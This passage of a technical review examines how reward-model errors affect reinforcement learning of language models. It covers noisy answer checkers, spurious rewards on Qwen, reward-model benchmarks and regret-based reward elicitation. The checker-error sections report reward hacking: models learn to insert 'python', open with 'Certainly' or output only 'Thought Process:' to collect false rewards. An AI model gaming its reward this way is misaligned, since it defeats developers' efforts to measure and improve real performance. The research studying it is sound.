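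They tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, with a high-quality reward model standing in for human preferences. They fitted five reward models to different mixtures of data and made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the stand-in's scores without changing their order. The sixth ranked every pair correctly, but its rewards had a variance of only 0.11, even after all the models' rewards were put on a common scale. One of the fitted models had a variance of 0.63 and ranked only 66% of pairs of the language model's own outputs correctly. Training with the perfectly accurate model still raised the true reward much more slowly than training with the less accurate ones.

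After one pass through the training data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own outputs. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was 0.94, with accuracy measured on both the model's own outputs and others. These figures come from a handful of rewards, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow to learn from, so they don't show that accuracy is generally unhelpful. In a second experiment, training with the publicly available reward model that had the highest variance produced the largest gain in that reward model's own score, but not the highest true reward, because the reward model was inaccurate.

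For the first couple of passes, training on some learned rewards worked better than training on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and sometimes fell. A developer's choice of reward model may therefore depend on how long they plan to train.

However, the starting variance cannot predict a stall. In the three-output example, it is 0.77 under the true reward and 0.04 under the altered reward, yet the model trains hundreds of times faster under the altered reward. The true reward scores the bad output far below the other two, so learning is quick at first. But the variance collapses once the model produces almost nothing but the mediocre output.

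### Offline training on wrong rewards

Some forms of training succeed even when the reward is wrong everywhere. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying anything itself. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents using five algorithms. In the Hopper task, where a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward quickly without falling, agents trained on the wrong rewards often did much better than the policy that produced the recordings, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true reward.

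The pessimism principle described earlier is part of the explanation. Recordings of Hopper stop when the robot falls, so a fall takes the agent outside the data, where a pessimistic agent assigns the lowest possible value. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the lowest possible reward is −1 per step. A fully pessimistic agent values a fall at −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. If the negated reward for hopping well is −0.8 per step, continuing to hop is worth −80, so the agent stays upright. If the agent instead treated a fall as the end of the episode, it would value the fall at 0 and fall immediately. When using wrong rewards, the researchers removed episode-ending transitions from these recordings, so the agent could not learn from the data that falling stops the negative rewards.

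An agent can stay upright without moving forward. The wrong rewards worked because the longer runs in these recordings also had higher true returns. More generally, Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent learns a good policy if every policy that stays within the data and does nearly as well as possible under the wrong reward is also nearly optimal under the true one. In that case, restricting the agent to the data rules out most of the policies that the error could have favoured.

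The reward mattered more where the recordings lacked this property. Every recorded run of HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, lasts exactly 1,000 steps, and in most cases agents trained on wrong rewards did no better than direct imitation. Recordings from a mixture of policies offered many ways to stay within the data, and agents trained on them generally did worse with wrong rewards than with the true reward. The algorithm also mattered, since one of the five failed almost completely with wrong rewards on a walking task.

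Varied data help a developer detect reward errors and raise the best return an agent can achieve with the true reward, but they also give an agent with a wrong reward more ways to behave badly. Narrow data alone do not prevent bad behaviour. Li and colleagues warn that if the recordings favour behaviour the user does not want, even the correct reward may not produce good behaviour.

### Random errors in answer checkers

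Tolerance of a different sort appears in training on maths and programming, where developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks the final answer or runs tests. Such a checker can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. Let a be the chance that it accepts a wrong answer and b the chance that it rejects a correct one, and suppose these errors are random. If the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average score of an answer is

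a + J × (true reward), where J = 1 − a − b.

Policy gradient compares each score with the average, so the constant a cancels and every advantage is multiplied by J. If J is positive, random errors slow training without changing its end result. At J = 0 the scores carry no information, and below 0 training favours wrong answers.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. In one, the researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which gives J = 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. It reached 75.9% with no rewards flipped and learned nothing with half of them flipped.

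Slower learning gives a worse result if training stops after a fixed number of steps. With a KL penalty, multiplying the reward by J also changes the end point, however long training lasts, because the best policy depends on the reward divided by β, the penalty's strength. The effect is the same as strengthening the penalty to β/J. If a model starts with 20% correct answers and β = 0.25, it ends with 93% correct when the checker makes no errors (J = 1) and 36% when J = 0.2.

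Gupta and Joshi report that randomly flipping rewards caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points in a study that used a fixed budget, a KL penalty and no clipping. Clipping limits how far each update can change the model, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, collapsed when researchers flipped 30% of the rewards, although J = 0.4 predicts only slower learning.

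J also counts wrong rejections and wrong acceptances equally, but they affect training differently. In a programming experiment with J = 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors.

Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers that they fail to recognise, for example because of unusual formatting. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a method that uses a small language model to review rejected answers, estimates how often the checker was wrong and corrects the training updates accordingly. Gupta and Joshi report that this sort of correction gained 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers, but failed when the answer key contained the model's own mistakes, even when researchers supplied the true error rates.

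### Errors that training can exploit

The formula for J holds only if the errors are independent of what the model writes. When the checker accepts wrong answers that have some recognisable feature, the model can learn to produce that feature. In arithmetic experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, accuracy was 85.6% with an accurate checker. It fell to 0.6% when the checker also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", and plateaued at 64.3% when the checker instead accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly". The model did not adopt a feature that earned the false reward only half the time.

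The damage depended on how often the model used the feature at the start, multiplied by how much extra reward the feature earned. The same product of probability and advantage made the mediocre output's logit rise so fast in the three-output example. A low error rate before training can therefore be misleading, because each false reward makes the next one more likely. In one training run with a language model as the judge, 94% of outputs ended up as just the words "Thought Process:".

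Some false acceptances stay harmless because the model does not learn to exploit them. In a programming study, incomplete tests raised the training reward by about 8 points without affecting accuracy on separate problems, and the false acceptances did not become more common over 800 training steps.

Wrong answer keys lie between these cases. Random flips reward a given wrong answer only some of the time, so their effect averages out over many samples. But a key that contains one of the model's common mistakes rewards that mistake every time. Gupta and Joshi report that such keys lowered accuracy across five maths benchmarks by 1.5 points when they covered 10% of questions and by 9.8 points when they covered all of them.

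### Random rewards and the Qwen results

The most surprising case of tolerance to reward errors is in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO on rewards of varying quality and measured the gain in its MATH-500 score.

| Reward | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
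| Random, half of all responses | 21.4 |
| Any response with a boxed answer | 13.8 |

Other models, Llama and OLMo (an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI), mostly improved little or got worse when trained with the same wrong rewards. Qwen's gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems written after the models' training data ended. On that test, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

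A random reward contains no information about which answers are correct, so the improvement must come from the model and the training algorithm. The first version of the paper did not settle the mechanism. In the 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to GRPO's clipping, which they show can strengthen habits the model already has. The arithmetic of clipping suggests how. Suppose an update can raise a word's probability by at most 20% of its current value. A word with a probability of 0.9 can rise by only 11% before reaching 1, so the limit does not affect it. A word with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. Random upward pushes therefore take full effect on likely words but not on rare ones.

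The researchers studied the model's habit of writing solutions as Python code without running it. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its answers, and those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training on random or wrong rewards, it did so in about 90% or more. The increase in code use explains only part of the gain in accuracy. Even if every answer used code and such answers stayed 60.9% accurate, overall accuracy would rise by 0.35 × (60.9 − 28.0) = 11.5 points, about half of the 21.4 observed.

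Critics dispute the explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the result to data contamination, in which the model had already seen the test problems. As evidence, Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which models were given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with only 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

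*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. It also notes that experiments in this debate use different prompts, and that Qwen-Math's starting accuracy can shift substantially when the prompt omits the usual instruction to box the answer, so some of an apparent gain could come from the model learning the expected format. Gupta and Joshi, who regard the question as open, add that one group found the clipping effect too small to explain the gains and saw improvements in models outside the Qwen family.

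Even models from the same family can respond differently to random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied random rewards to versions of OLMo-2 from different stages of its original training. One version changed more than another even when both trained on identical outputs and rewards. Prompts made of random text also led to sharply different accuracy depending on whether they came with a maths instruction.

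Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use Qwen, so much of the evidence that training tolerates wrong rewards may not carry over to other models. The lay summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including training on random or wrong rewards as a control. Li and colleagues propose a similar control for offline learning. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves by 29.1 points with correct rewards and by 21.4 points with this control, so only 7.7 points of the improvement depend on whether the reward was right.

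## Do harm-weighted scores predict which reward model trains the better language model?

Developers usually have to choose a reward model before they know how training on it will turn out. The score they normally use ignores the language model and the training algorithm, although both affect which errors matter. A newer score leaves out some misrankings that are unlikely to do harm. It usually predicts the result of training better, but still only weakly.

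### How developers score reward models

The standard test of a reward model uses a fixed set of comparisons. Each example in *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark of this kind, consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, so random guessing gives a ranking accuracy of 50%. The method is popular largely because it needs only a judgement about which response is better, not a measurement of the true reward. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes two later benchmarks. RM-Bench tests sensitivity to subtle changes in content and robustness to differences in style, and RMB covers 49 real-world scenarios.

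*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the original benchmark, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In five of its six categories, the reward model has to score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing would score 25%. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower than on the original. The best of them averaged 84.1 but scored 66.3 on prompts with precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still uses this benchmark, asking language models that act as judges to pick the best of the four responses.

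Both formats count every misranking alike. In the four-outcome example, where A, B, C and D are truly worth 10, 8, 2 and 0, a best-of-four test would pass learned rewards 1, 2, 5 and 6, which all put A first, and fail 3 and 4. That is the right result for an agent that always takes the top-scoring outcome, but the test treats 3 and 4 the same, although the agent loses 2 in true value under one and 10 under the other. In a real benchmark, the four responses are also a tiny sample of what a language model could write, so a pass does not show that the correct response would outscore every other response the model could produce.

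### Accuracy and best-of-n sampling

Accuracy predicts performance best when the reward model only picks from a set of responses. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way. They used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, to generate 16 responses to each prompt, with prompts drawn from seven sets of tasks, including maths, programming and factual questions. Each reward model then picked the responses it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87.

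That figure covers reward models ranging from poor to excellent, while a developer usually chooses among good ones. If the candidates' benchmark scores were spread only a quarter as widely, with the same scatter around the trend, the correlation would be about 0.40.

Wen and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment, the one in which ten reward models trained with different shares of flipped labels took turns as the true reward. They could not calculate regret exactly, because the best possible policy is unknown, so they used a ratio instead:

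NDR = [J_R(π̂) − J_R(π₀)] / [J_R(π_R) − J_R(π₀)]

Here π₀ is the starting model, and π̂ and π_R are the policies obtained by optimising the learned reward and the true reward, respectively, with the same settings. NDR stands for "normalised drop ratio", but higher values are better. If the true return is 2 at the start, 10 after optimising the true reward and 6 after optimising the learned one, NDR is 4/8 = 0.5. A negative value means that optimising the learned reward lowered the true return.

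The ten reward models all started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gave 90 pairs of true and learned reward. For best-of-n, each reward model picked from 1,280 responses to each of 2,733 RewardBench prompts. The 0.75 rank correlation between accuracy and NDR is less certain than it would be with 90 independent pairs, because each reward model appears in 18 of the pairs.

The correlation depended on the choice of test prompts. Accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with performance on maths prompts, while accuracy on programming prompts had a correlation of only 0.24 with maths performance. Paraphrasing the test prompts had little effect. Increasing the number of responses per prompt from two to five raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66.

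Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would reveal if errors were as simple as possible. Suppose the true reward is normally distributed and the learned reward adds independent, normally distributed noise. Accuracy then determines how much of any gain in learned reward is real. They solved the equation numerically, but it also has a closed form:

share of the gain that is real = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½)),

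where π is the number 3.14…, not a policy. At 75% accuracy, half of the gain is real, and at 90% accuracy, about 90% of it is.

Actual reward models did not always follow this curve. When the true reward was the model trained without flipped labels, selecting more strongly with the other models hardly lowered the true reward. When the true reward was the model trained with 15% of labels flipped, stronger selection lowered it for nearly all the other models, including some with similar accuracy. So a developer can't infer the risk of over-optimisation from accuracy alone.

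### Accuracy and training

Accuracy predicts the outcome less well when developers train a language model on the reward. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, which used PPO, a common policy-gradient method, the correlation was lower, at 0.61. Paraphrasing more of the test prompts steadily weakened it. Matching the category of prompts no longer helped either, and accuracy on safety prompts predicted performance on maths prompts better (0.31) than accuracy on maths prompts did (0.15). The researchers suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during training.

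The comparisons on which accuracy best predicted performance also differed between the two methods. For best-of-n, they paired a middling chosen response with a poor rejected one, while for PPO they paired one of the best responses with a rejected middling one. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO's stronger optimisation, which moves the language model to responses near the top of the range, so mistakes about middling responses no longer matter much.

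Adding a KL penalty of strength 0.05 raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.67. However, with the penalty, the policy trained on the most accurate reward model tended to rank lower among the nine. The 0.48 is also well below the 0.61 that the same paper reports for training without a penalty in its main experiment. The paper does not explain the difference, so part of the apparent improvement could be noise.

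Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO on 17 reward models. Before PPO, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks. A version trained directly on the same preference data, without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3. Reward models with very low benchmark scores trained worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all trained policies that averaged close to 60.3. Within that range, a higher benchmark score did little to predict which reward model would train the better policy.

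The exceptions were reward models that started from a different base model than the language model, or were trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO. Policies trained with them did much worse, and some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores gave little or no improvement. The same reward models still worked well for best-of-n. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own language model, instead of using the finished reward model.

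Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes to judge the trained models. They took nine reward models that did well on RewardBench and used each one's choices to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses. For each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model scored 16 responses, and the highest-scoring one became the preferred response. They then put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

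The trained models had ratings between 1,172 and 1,216, compared with 1,178 for the original model. Four rated lower than the original, though by less than the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated model. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings, perhaps partly because the researchers had chosen only reward models with high scores.

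Accuracy on a separate set of 16,038 human comparisons was the best predictor of the final ratings, with a correlation of about 0.77. Scoring the same comparisons by each reward model's ranking of 20 language models gave almost no correlation with those ratings. Accuracy on a reward model's weaker categories predicted better than its average accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any category. But they compared many metrics on only nine reward models, so the highest correlations are probably overestimates. The language models were also trained with DPO, which doesn't generate new responses during training, so they had less opportunity to find responses that the reward model overrates.

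Shang and colleagues cite *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) as further evidence that a reward model's accuracy often correlates poorly with the performance of the language model trained with it.

### Leaving out misrankings that are unlikely to do harm

Shang and colleagues propose a modified score, harm-aware accuracy, based on their finding that errors on responses with below-average learned reward are usually benign.

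For each test prompt, let y⁺ be the preferred response and y₁⁻, y₂⁻, … the dispreferred ones. Let V̄ be the average learned reward of responses that the language model writes before training, which the researchers estimate from ten samples. Ordinary accuracy counts the prompt as correct if every dispreferred response scores below y⁺. Harm-aware accuracy counts it as correct if

max over k of r̂(y_k⁻) < max{r̂(y⁺), V̄},

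where r̂ is the learned reward. A misranking is left out only if all the dispreferred responses score below the average.

Learned reward 2 from the four-outcome example gives A, B, C and D scores of 10, 8, 0 and 2, which wrongly ranks D above C. If the starting policy produces all four outcomes equally often, the average score is 5. Harm-aware accuracy does not count this mistake because D's score is below the average. Learned reward 3 wrongly ranks B above A. The average is again 5, but B's score of 10 is above it, so this mistake counts. The table applies the same rule to all six learned rewards and shows the regret for an agent that always takes the highest-scoring outcome.

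| | Learned reward for A, B, C, D | Pairs correct, ordinary | Pairs correct, harm-aware | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25, 21, 9, 5 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 10, 8, 0, 2 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 8, 10, 2, 0 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 10, 8, 2, 11 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 10, 8, 2, −11 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 10, 0, 9, 9 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 |

Harm-aware accuracy distinguishes learned rewards 2 and 3, which ordinary accuracy cannot do, but it still scores learned rewards 4 and 6 the same. Policy gradient gives some reason to penalise learned reward 6. Under that reward, C and D score above the average of 7, so training at first replaces B with C and D as well as A, and the true reward falls before A becomes dominant.

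The score depends on the starting policy. Suppose the policy produces C 90% of the time, D 8%, and A and B 1% each. The average reward under learned reward 2 is then only 0.34, so ranking D above C counts as a mistake. It should, because D's logit now rises faster than any other at the start of training.

Harm-aware accuracy can also omit a harmful mistake. If a reward model scores both responses below average, the metric leaves out the misranking even when the preferred response is the best one the language model could give. Training would then make that response less likely.

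Shang and colleagues also tried weighting the examples so that those with improbable responses would count for less. They multiplied the probabilities of the responses in each example, after taking the nth root of each to adjust for length, where n is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the response. Without this adjustment, long responses would have almost no weight, but it also makes the weights much more even than the real probabilities. If the average token probability is 0.5 in one 100-token response and 0.25 in another, the first is 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely but gets only twice the weight.

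### Thirteen reward models and four language models

To test these scores, Shang and colleagues trained each of four small language models on each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. They used RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as a substitute for the true reward, both to label the test comparisons and to measure how much each language model improved.

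Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did. Weighting by probability did not consistently help. The next table is calculated from Shang and colleagues' results for each reward model. "Loss" is the share of the largest available improvement that a developer would miss by choosing the reward model with the highest score.

| Language model | Rank correlation, ordinary | Rank correlation, harm-aware | Loss, ordinary | Loss, harm-aware |
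| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

All the correlations were below 0.4 before rounding. The new score picked the best reward model for both Llama models, but for OLMo it picked a worse one than ordinary accuracy did. For Qwen, the two scores differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The Qwen model had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and its own responses probably scored so low that almost every dispreferred response in the test was above its average, so there were almost no misrankings to leave out. For the larger Llama model, leaving out misrankings raised accuracy by 5 to 11 percentage points.

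With only 13 reward models, two unrelated rankings would typically correlate at about 0.3, positively or negatively, by chance. An increase from 0.1 to 0.3 is therefore weak evidence by itself. Shang and colleagues found similar trends with another dataset, another stand-in for the true reward and another method of judging the trained models. These tests make the result more convincing, but they are not independent confirmations because they reused most of the same reward models.

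### Why prediction remains weak

Both kinds of accuracy rely on rankings, which do not show how much better one response is than another. Shang and colleagues think this limits how well any such score can predict performance. The Ties category in *RewardBench 2* recovers a little of the missing information. It uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and checks whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A reward model that scores "red" far above "green" would do badly even if it ranked both above every wrong answer. Most preference data cannot be used for this check because they record only which response people preferred.

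Test prompts often differ from the prompts used in training. Accuracy predicted performance much less well when Shang and colleagues measured it on RewardBench 2 instead of on prompts from the training set. For OLMo, the reward model with the highest accuracy on RewardBench 2 gave the smallest improvement of the 13 reward models tested, and the two with the lowest accuracy gave the largest improvements.

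The result also depends on the language model. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward ranked 82.8% of the UltraFeedback pairs correctly, placing sixth of 13 reward models. It improved OLMo more than any other reward model did, but it was the worst choice for the other three language models and left two of them worse than before training. When a GPT model compared the smaller Llama model's responses from before and after training, it preferred the later ones in less than 1% of cases. Such a severe failure suggests that training led the model to produce responses that InternLM2 overrates and that the test comparisons didn't include.

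Ordinary accuracy cannot reflect this, because it doesn't depend on which language model a developer plans to train. Harm-aware accuracy does, but only through the language model's average reward at the start of training. InternLM2's harm-aware accuracy was almost the same for the smaller Llama model (85.0%) as for OLMo (85.4%), even though one collapsed when trained with it and the other did better than with any alternative reward model.

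Choosing a reward model from the same family as the language model does not fully solve the problem either, although the results of Malik and colleagues support doing so. In Shang and colleagues' experiments, the best reward model for Qwen was built on Llama.

### Using one reward model to judge another

Most of these experiments use a reward model in place of the true reward, because people cannot score the thousands of responses involved. This substitute has errors of its own. If a reward model under test shares some of them, it will appear more accurate than it is, and the language model trained on it will appear to perform better than it does. Accuracy and performance can then be highly correlated even if people would disagree with both scores.

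Shang and colleagues' results show how much the choice of stand-in for the true reward can matter. For the smaller Llama model, they repeated the experiment with a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series as the true reward, and ArmoRM became one of the 13 reward models under test. Calculated from the published results, the rank correlation with improvement rose from −0.1 to about 0.8 for ordinary accuracy and from 0.4 to about 0.9 for harm-aware accuracy. The five other models in the series ranked in the top five for improvement, but they had ranked in the middle when ArmoRM was the true reward. Among the eight reward models from outside the series, the correlation for ordinary accuracy was only about 0.5.

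The high correlations are therefore probably due partly to the reward models being closely related. The same concern applies to Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which all ten reward models, including the one used as the true reward, shared a base model and differed only in how many training labels were flipped. When they varied the reward models in other ways, the correlation for best-of-n was noticeably lower for models trained on different amounts of data than for models of different sizes trained on the same data.

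The choice of judge can also change which reward model looks best. For the larger Llama model, OffsetBias had the highest ordinary accuracy of the 13 reward models, but the language model trained on it came sixth when ArmoRM measured the improvement and last when a GPT model compared responses. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest accuracy, but the language model trained on it came second with ArmoRM and first with GPT. The GPT comparison used one training run per reward model, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

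Human votes avoid this problem, but they are expensive to collect, so Frick and colleagues could test only nine reward models. Voters can also reward style over substance. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final ratings for response style, accuracy on human preferences predicted them slightly less well, while accuracy on questions with checkable answers predicted them as well as before.

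## How can reward error be weighted by its effect on decisions?

The signed regret bound weights each error by how much more often the trained policy makes a transition than the truly best policy does, so calculating it requires the true reward. A developer normally has only partial knowledge, such as a range of possible values for each reward, and can ask people a limited number of questions. Several methods use that knowledge to find which uncertainties could change the agent's choice, and how much true reward could be lost as a result.

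Suppose an agent has three options. A is worth 10, B is worth 6 or 12 with equal chance, and C is worth −20 or 4 with equal chance. C is far more uncertain than B, because its possible values are 24 apart instead of 6. But only learning B's value can change the agent's choice, because B is better than A if it is worth 12, whereas C is worse than A in either case.

### Minimising the worst possible regret

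Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, start from the set of rewards that are still possible given the user's answers so far. The maximum regret of a policy π is the most it could lose under any of them:

MR(π) = max over possible R of [J_R(π*_R) − J_R(π)],

where π*_R is the best policy for R. The minimax-regret policy is the one with the smallest maximum regret. It is the best move in a game against an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the reward that makes it look worst.

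In the example, the agent can lose at most 2 by choosing A, if B is worth 12. It can lose up to 4 by choosing B and up to 32 by choosing C. It should therefore take A or, if it can randomise, take A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, which limits the expected loss to 4/3. Learning C's value leaves these figures unchanged, while learning B's reduces the worst regret to zero.

Maximin, a more common cautious rule, picks the policy with the best worst-case return. If the only options were A, worth 10, and one worth between 9 and 100, maximin would pick A and risk missing out on 90. Minimax regret would pick the other option, which can fall short of A by at most 1.

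Regan and Boutilier asked questions of the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?", with b halfway along the current range, so each answer halves the range. They compared two ways of choosing which reward to ask about. The first picks the reward with the widest range. The second multiplies each range's width by how often the minimax-regret policy or the adversary's best alternative collects that reward, whichever is more often, and picks the reward with the largest product. If neither policy ever collects a reward, narrowing its range does not reduce the worst regret.

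They tested both ways of choosing questions on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. With the visitation-weighted questions, the agent had a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. Its policy was nearly optimal after fewer than 50, but proving that took more questions. At the end, the ranges of possible reward values still had 67.8% of their original total width. Asking about the widest range instead cut the total width to 15.6% of the original but reduced regret more slowly.

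Regan and Boutilier also tested a larger task, dividing computing resources between two servers, which had 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12% of the combinations. When they instead weighted the questions by how often a maximin policy visited each combination, the questions covered 68%, and regret was higher.

Exact calculation is practical only for small problems, because finding the adversary's worst reward is slow. For the server task, Regan and Boutilier used an approximation that can understate the worst regret, so a figure near zero there does not prove that the worst regret is small. The method also assumes that the user answers every question correctly. If B is worth 6 and the user mistakenly says it is worth at least 9, the developer will rule out the true value. The agent will then take B, and its calculated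 worst regret will be zero although its actual regret is 4.

Minimax regret also ignores how likely each reward is. If B were almost certainly worth 6 but had a one-in-a-million chance of being worth 1,000, the rule would select B because choosing A could lose 990, even though A would be better by almost 4 on average.

The same criterion can cover uncertainty about the environment. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies it to a finite list of decision problems that may differ in rewards, transition probabilities and starting states.

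### Expected regret and the value of an answer

If the developer can assign probabilities to the possible rewards, the natural measure is expected regret, the average loss over those rewards weighted by their probabilities. This is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 for A, 2 for B and 19 for C, so A is again the best choice.

The value of information is how much an answer would raise the expected return of the best choice:

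value of a question = E[best expected return after the answer] − best expected return now.

| What the developer learns | Best choice afterwards | Expected true return | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | A | 10 | – |
| C's value | A in either case | 10 | 0 |
| B's value | B if it is worth 12, otherwise A | 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 10 = 11 | 1 |
| Both values | B if it is worth 12, otherwise A | 11 | 1 |

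Other measures of uncertainty lead to different choices. C's value has a variance of 144 and B's has a variance of 9, so a developer who asked about the value with the largest variance would ask about C. A developer who tried to learn as much as possible about the reward would have no reason to prefer either question, because each answer reveals which of two equally likely values is true and so provides one bit of information.

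The expected regret of the current choice is also an upper limit on the gain from asking any number of questions. Here the limit is 1, so if the penalty for getting an answer is larger than that, the agent should act without asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to decide whether an assistant should ask the user a question or act. The calculation subtracts penalties for asking and acting, and allows for the chance that the user will correct a wrong action afterwards.

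Unreliable answers are worth less, and sometimes nothing. Suppose the expert's answer about B is right 80% of the time. If the expert says 12, B's expected value rises to 10.8, so the agent takes B and expects to gain 0.8 over A. The expert says 12 half the time, so the question is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the expert is right only 60% of the time, an answer of 12 raises B's expected value only to 9.6, so the agent takes A whatever the answer is, and the question has no value by itself. But two independent answers of this quality are worth 0.04 together, because the agent switches to B if both are 12, so a method that values questions one at a time would never ask the first even when asking both is worthwhile.

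### Estimating the loss from demonstrations

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an expert's demonstrations to estimate how probable each reward function is. They consider a reward more likely if the expert's actions have high value under it. They then draw many rewards according to these probabilities, find the best policy for each, and calculate the policy under evaluation's loss relative to that best policy. The value at risk is a chosen percentile of these losses, such as the 95th.

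In a test on 200 random grids, where rewards depended on the type of terrain, the method's upper bound on the policy's loss averaged 0.94 from a single demonstration. The true loss was below the bound in 98% of the grids. An older guarantee by Syed and Schapire gave a bound of 142.6 from one demonstration, although no policy in these grids can lose more than 10, and it would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. But the newer method's advantage depends on having the right model of how likely each reward is, which the older guarantee doesn't need.

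In a driving simulation, Brown and Niekum used one demonstration of safe driving to judge three policies. The first kept mostly to the right-hand lane and avoided other cars, the second ignored other cars, and the third tried to hit them. The value at risk ranked them correctly, at 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44. A worst-case bound rated the first policy worst, because the demonstration used all the lanes and that policy mostly used one. The bound allowed for a reward that depended only on the choice of lane, even though the demonstrator carefully avoided collisions, which made such a reward very unlikely.

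Value at risk does not measure the size of losses beyond the chosen percentile. A policy with a 1% chance of losing 100 has an expected regret of 1, but its 95th-percentile loss is zero. Brown and Niekum suggest one alternative, conditional value at risk, which averages the losses in the tail. Computing value at risk is also slow, because it requires solving the whole decision problem again for each sampled reward.

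*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses this measure to choose where the agent asks for a demonstration, which is the state from which its current policy has the highest value at risk. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a large possible loss from one state may come from a choice the agent makes several moves later, in which case a demonstration of that later choice would be more useful.

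### Questions that separate the candidate policies

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for asking only about differences between the policies that could still be best. In the introductory example, a robot has four moves to collect food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. Only two routes could be best. Both pick up the cherry and neither picks up the pear, so the robot needs to ask only two questions instead of four, one about the apple and one about the corn.

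Their method, IDRL, repeats these steps:

1. Draw several rewards from the current probabilities and find a good policy for each. These are the candidates.
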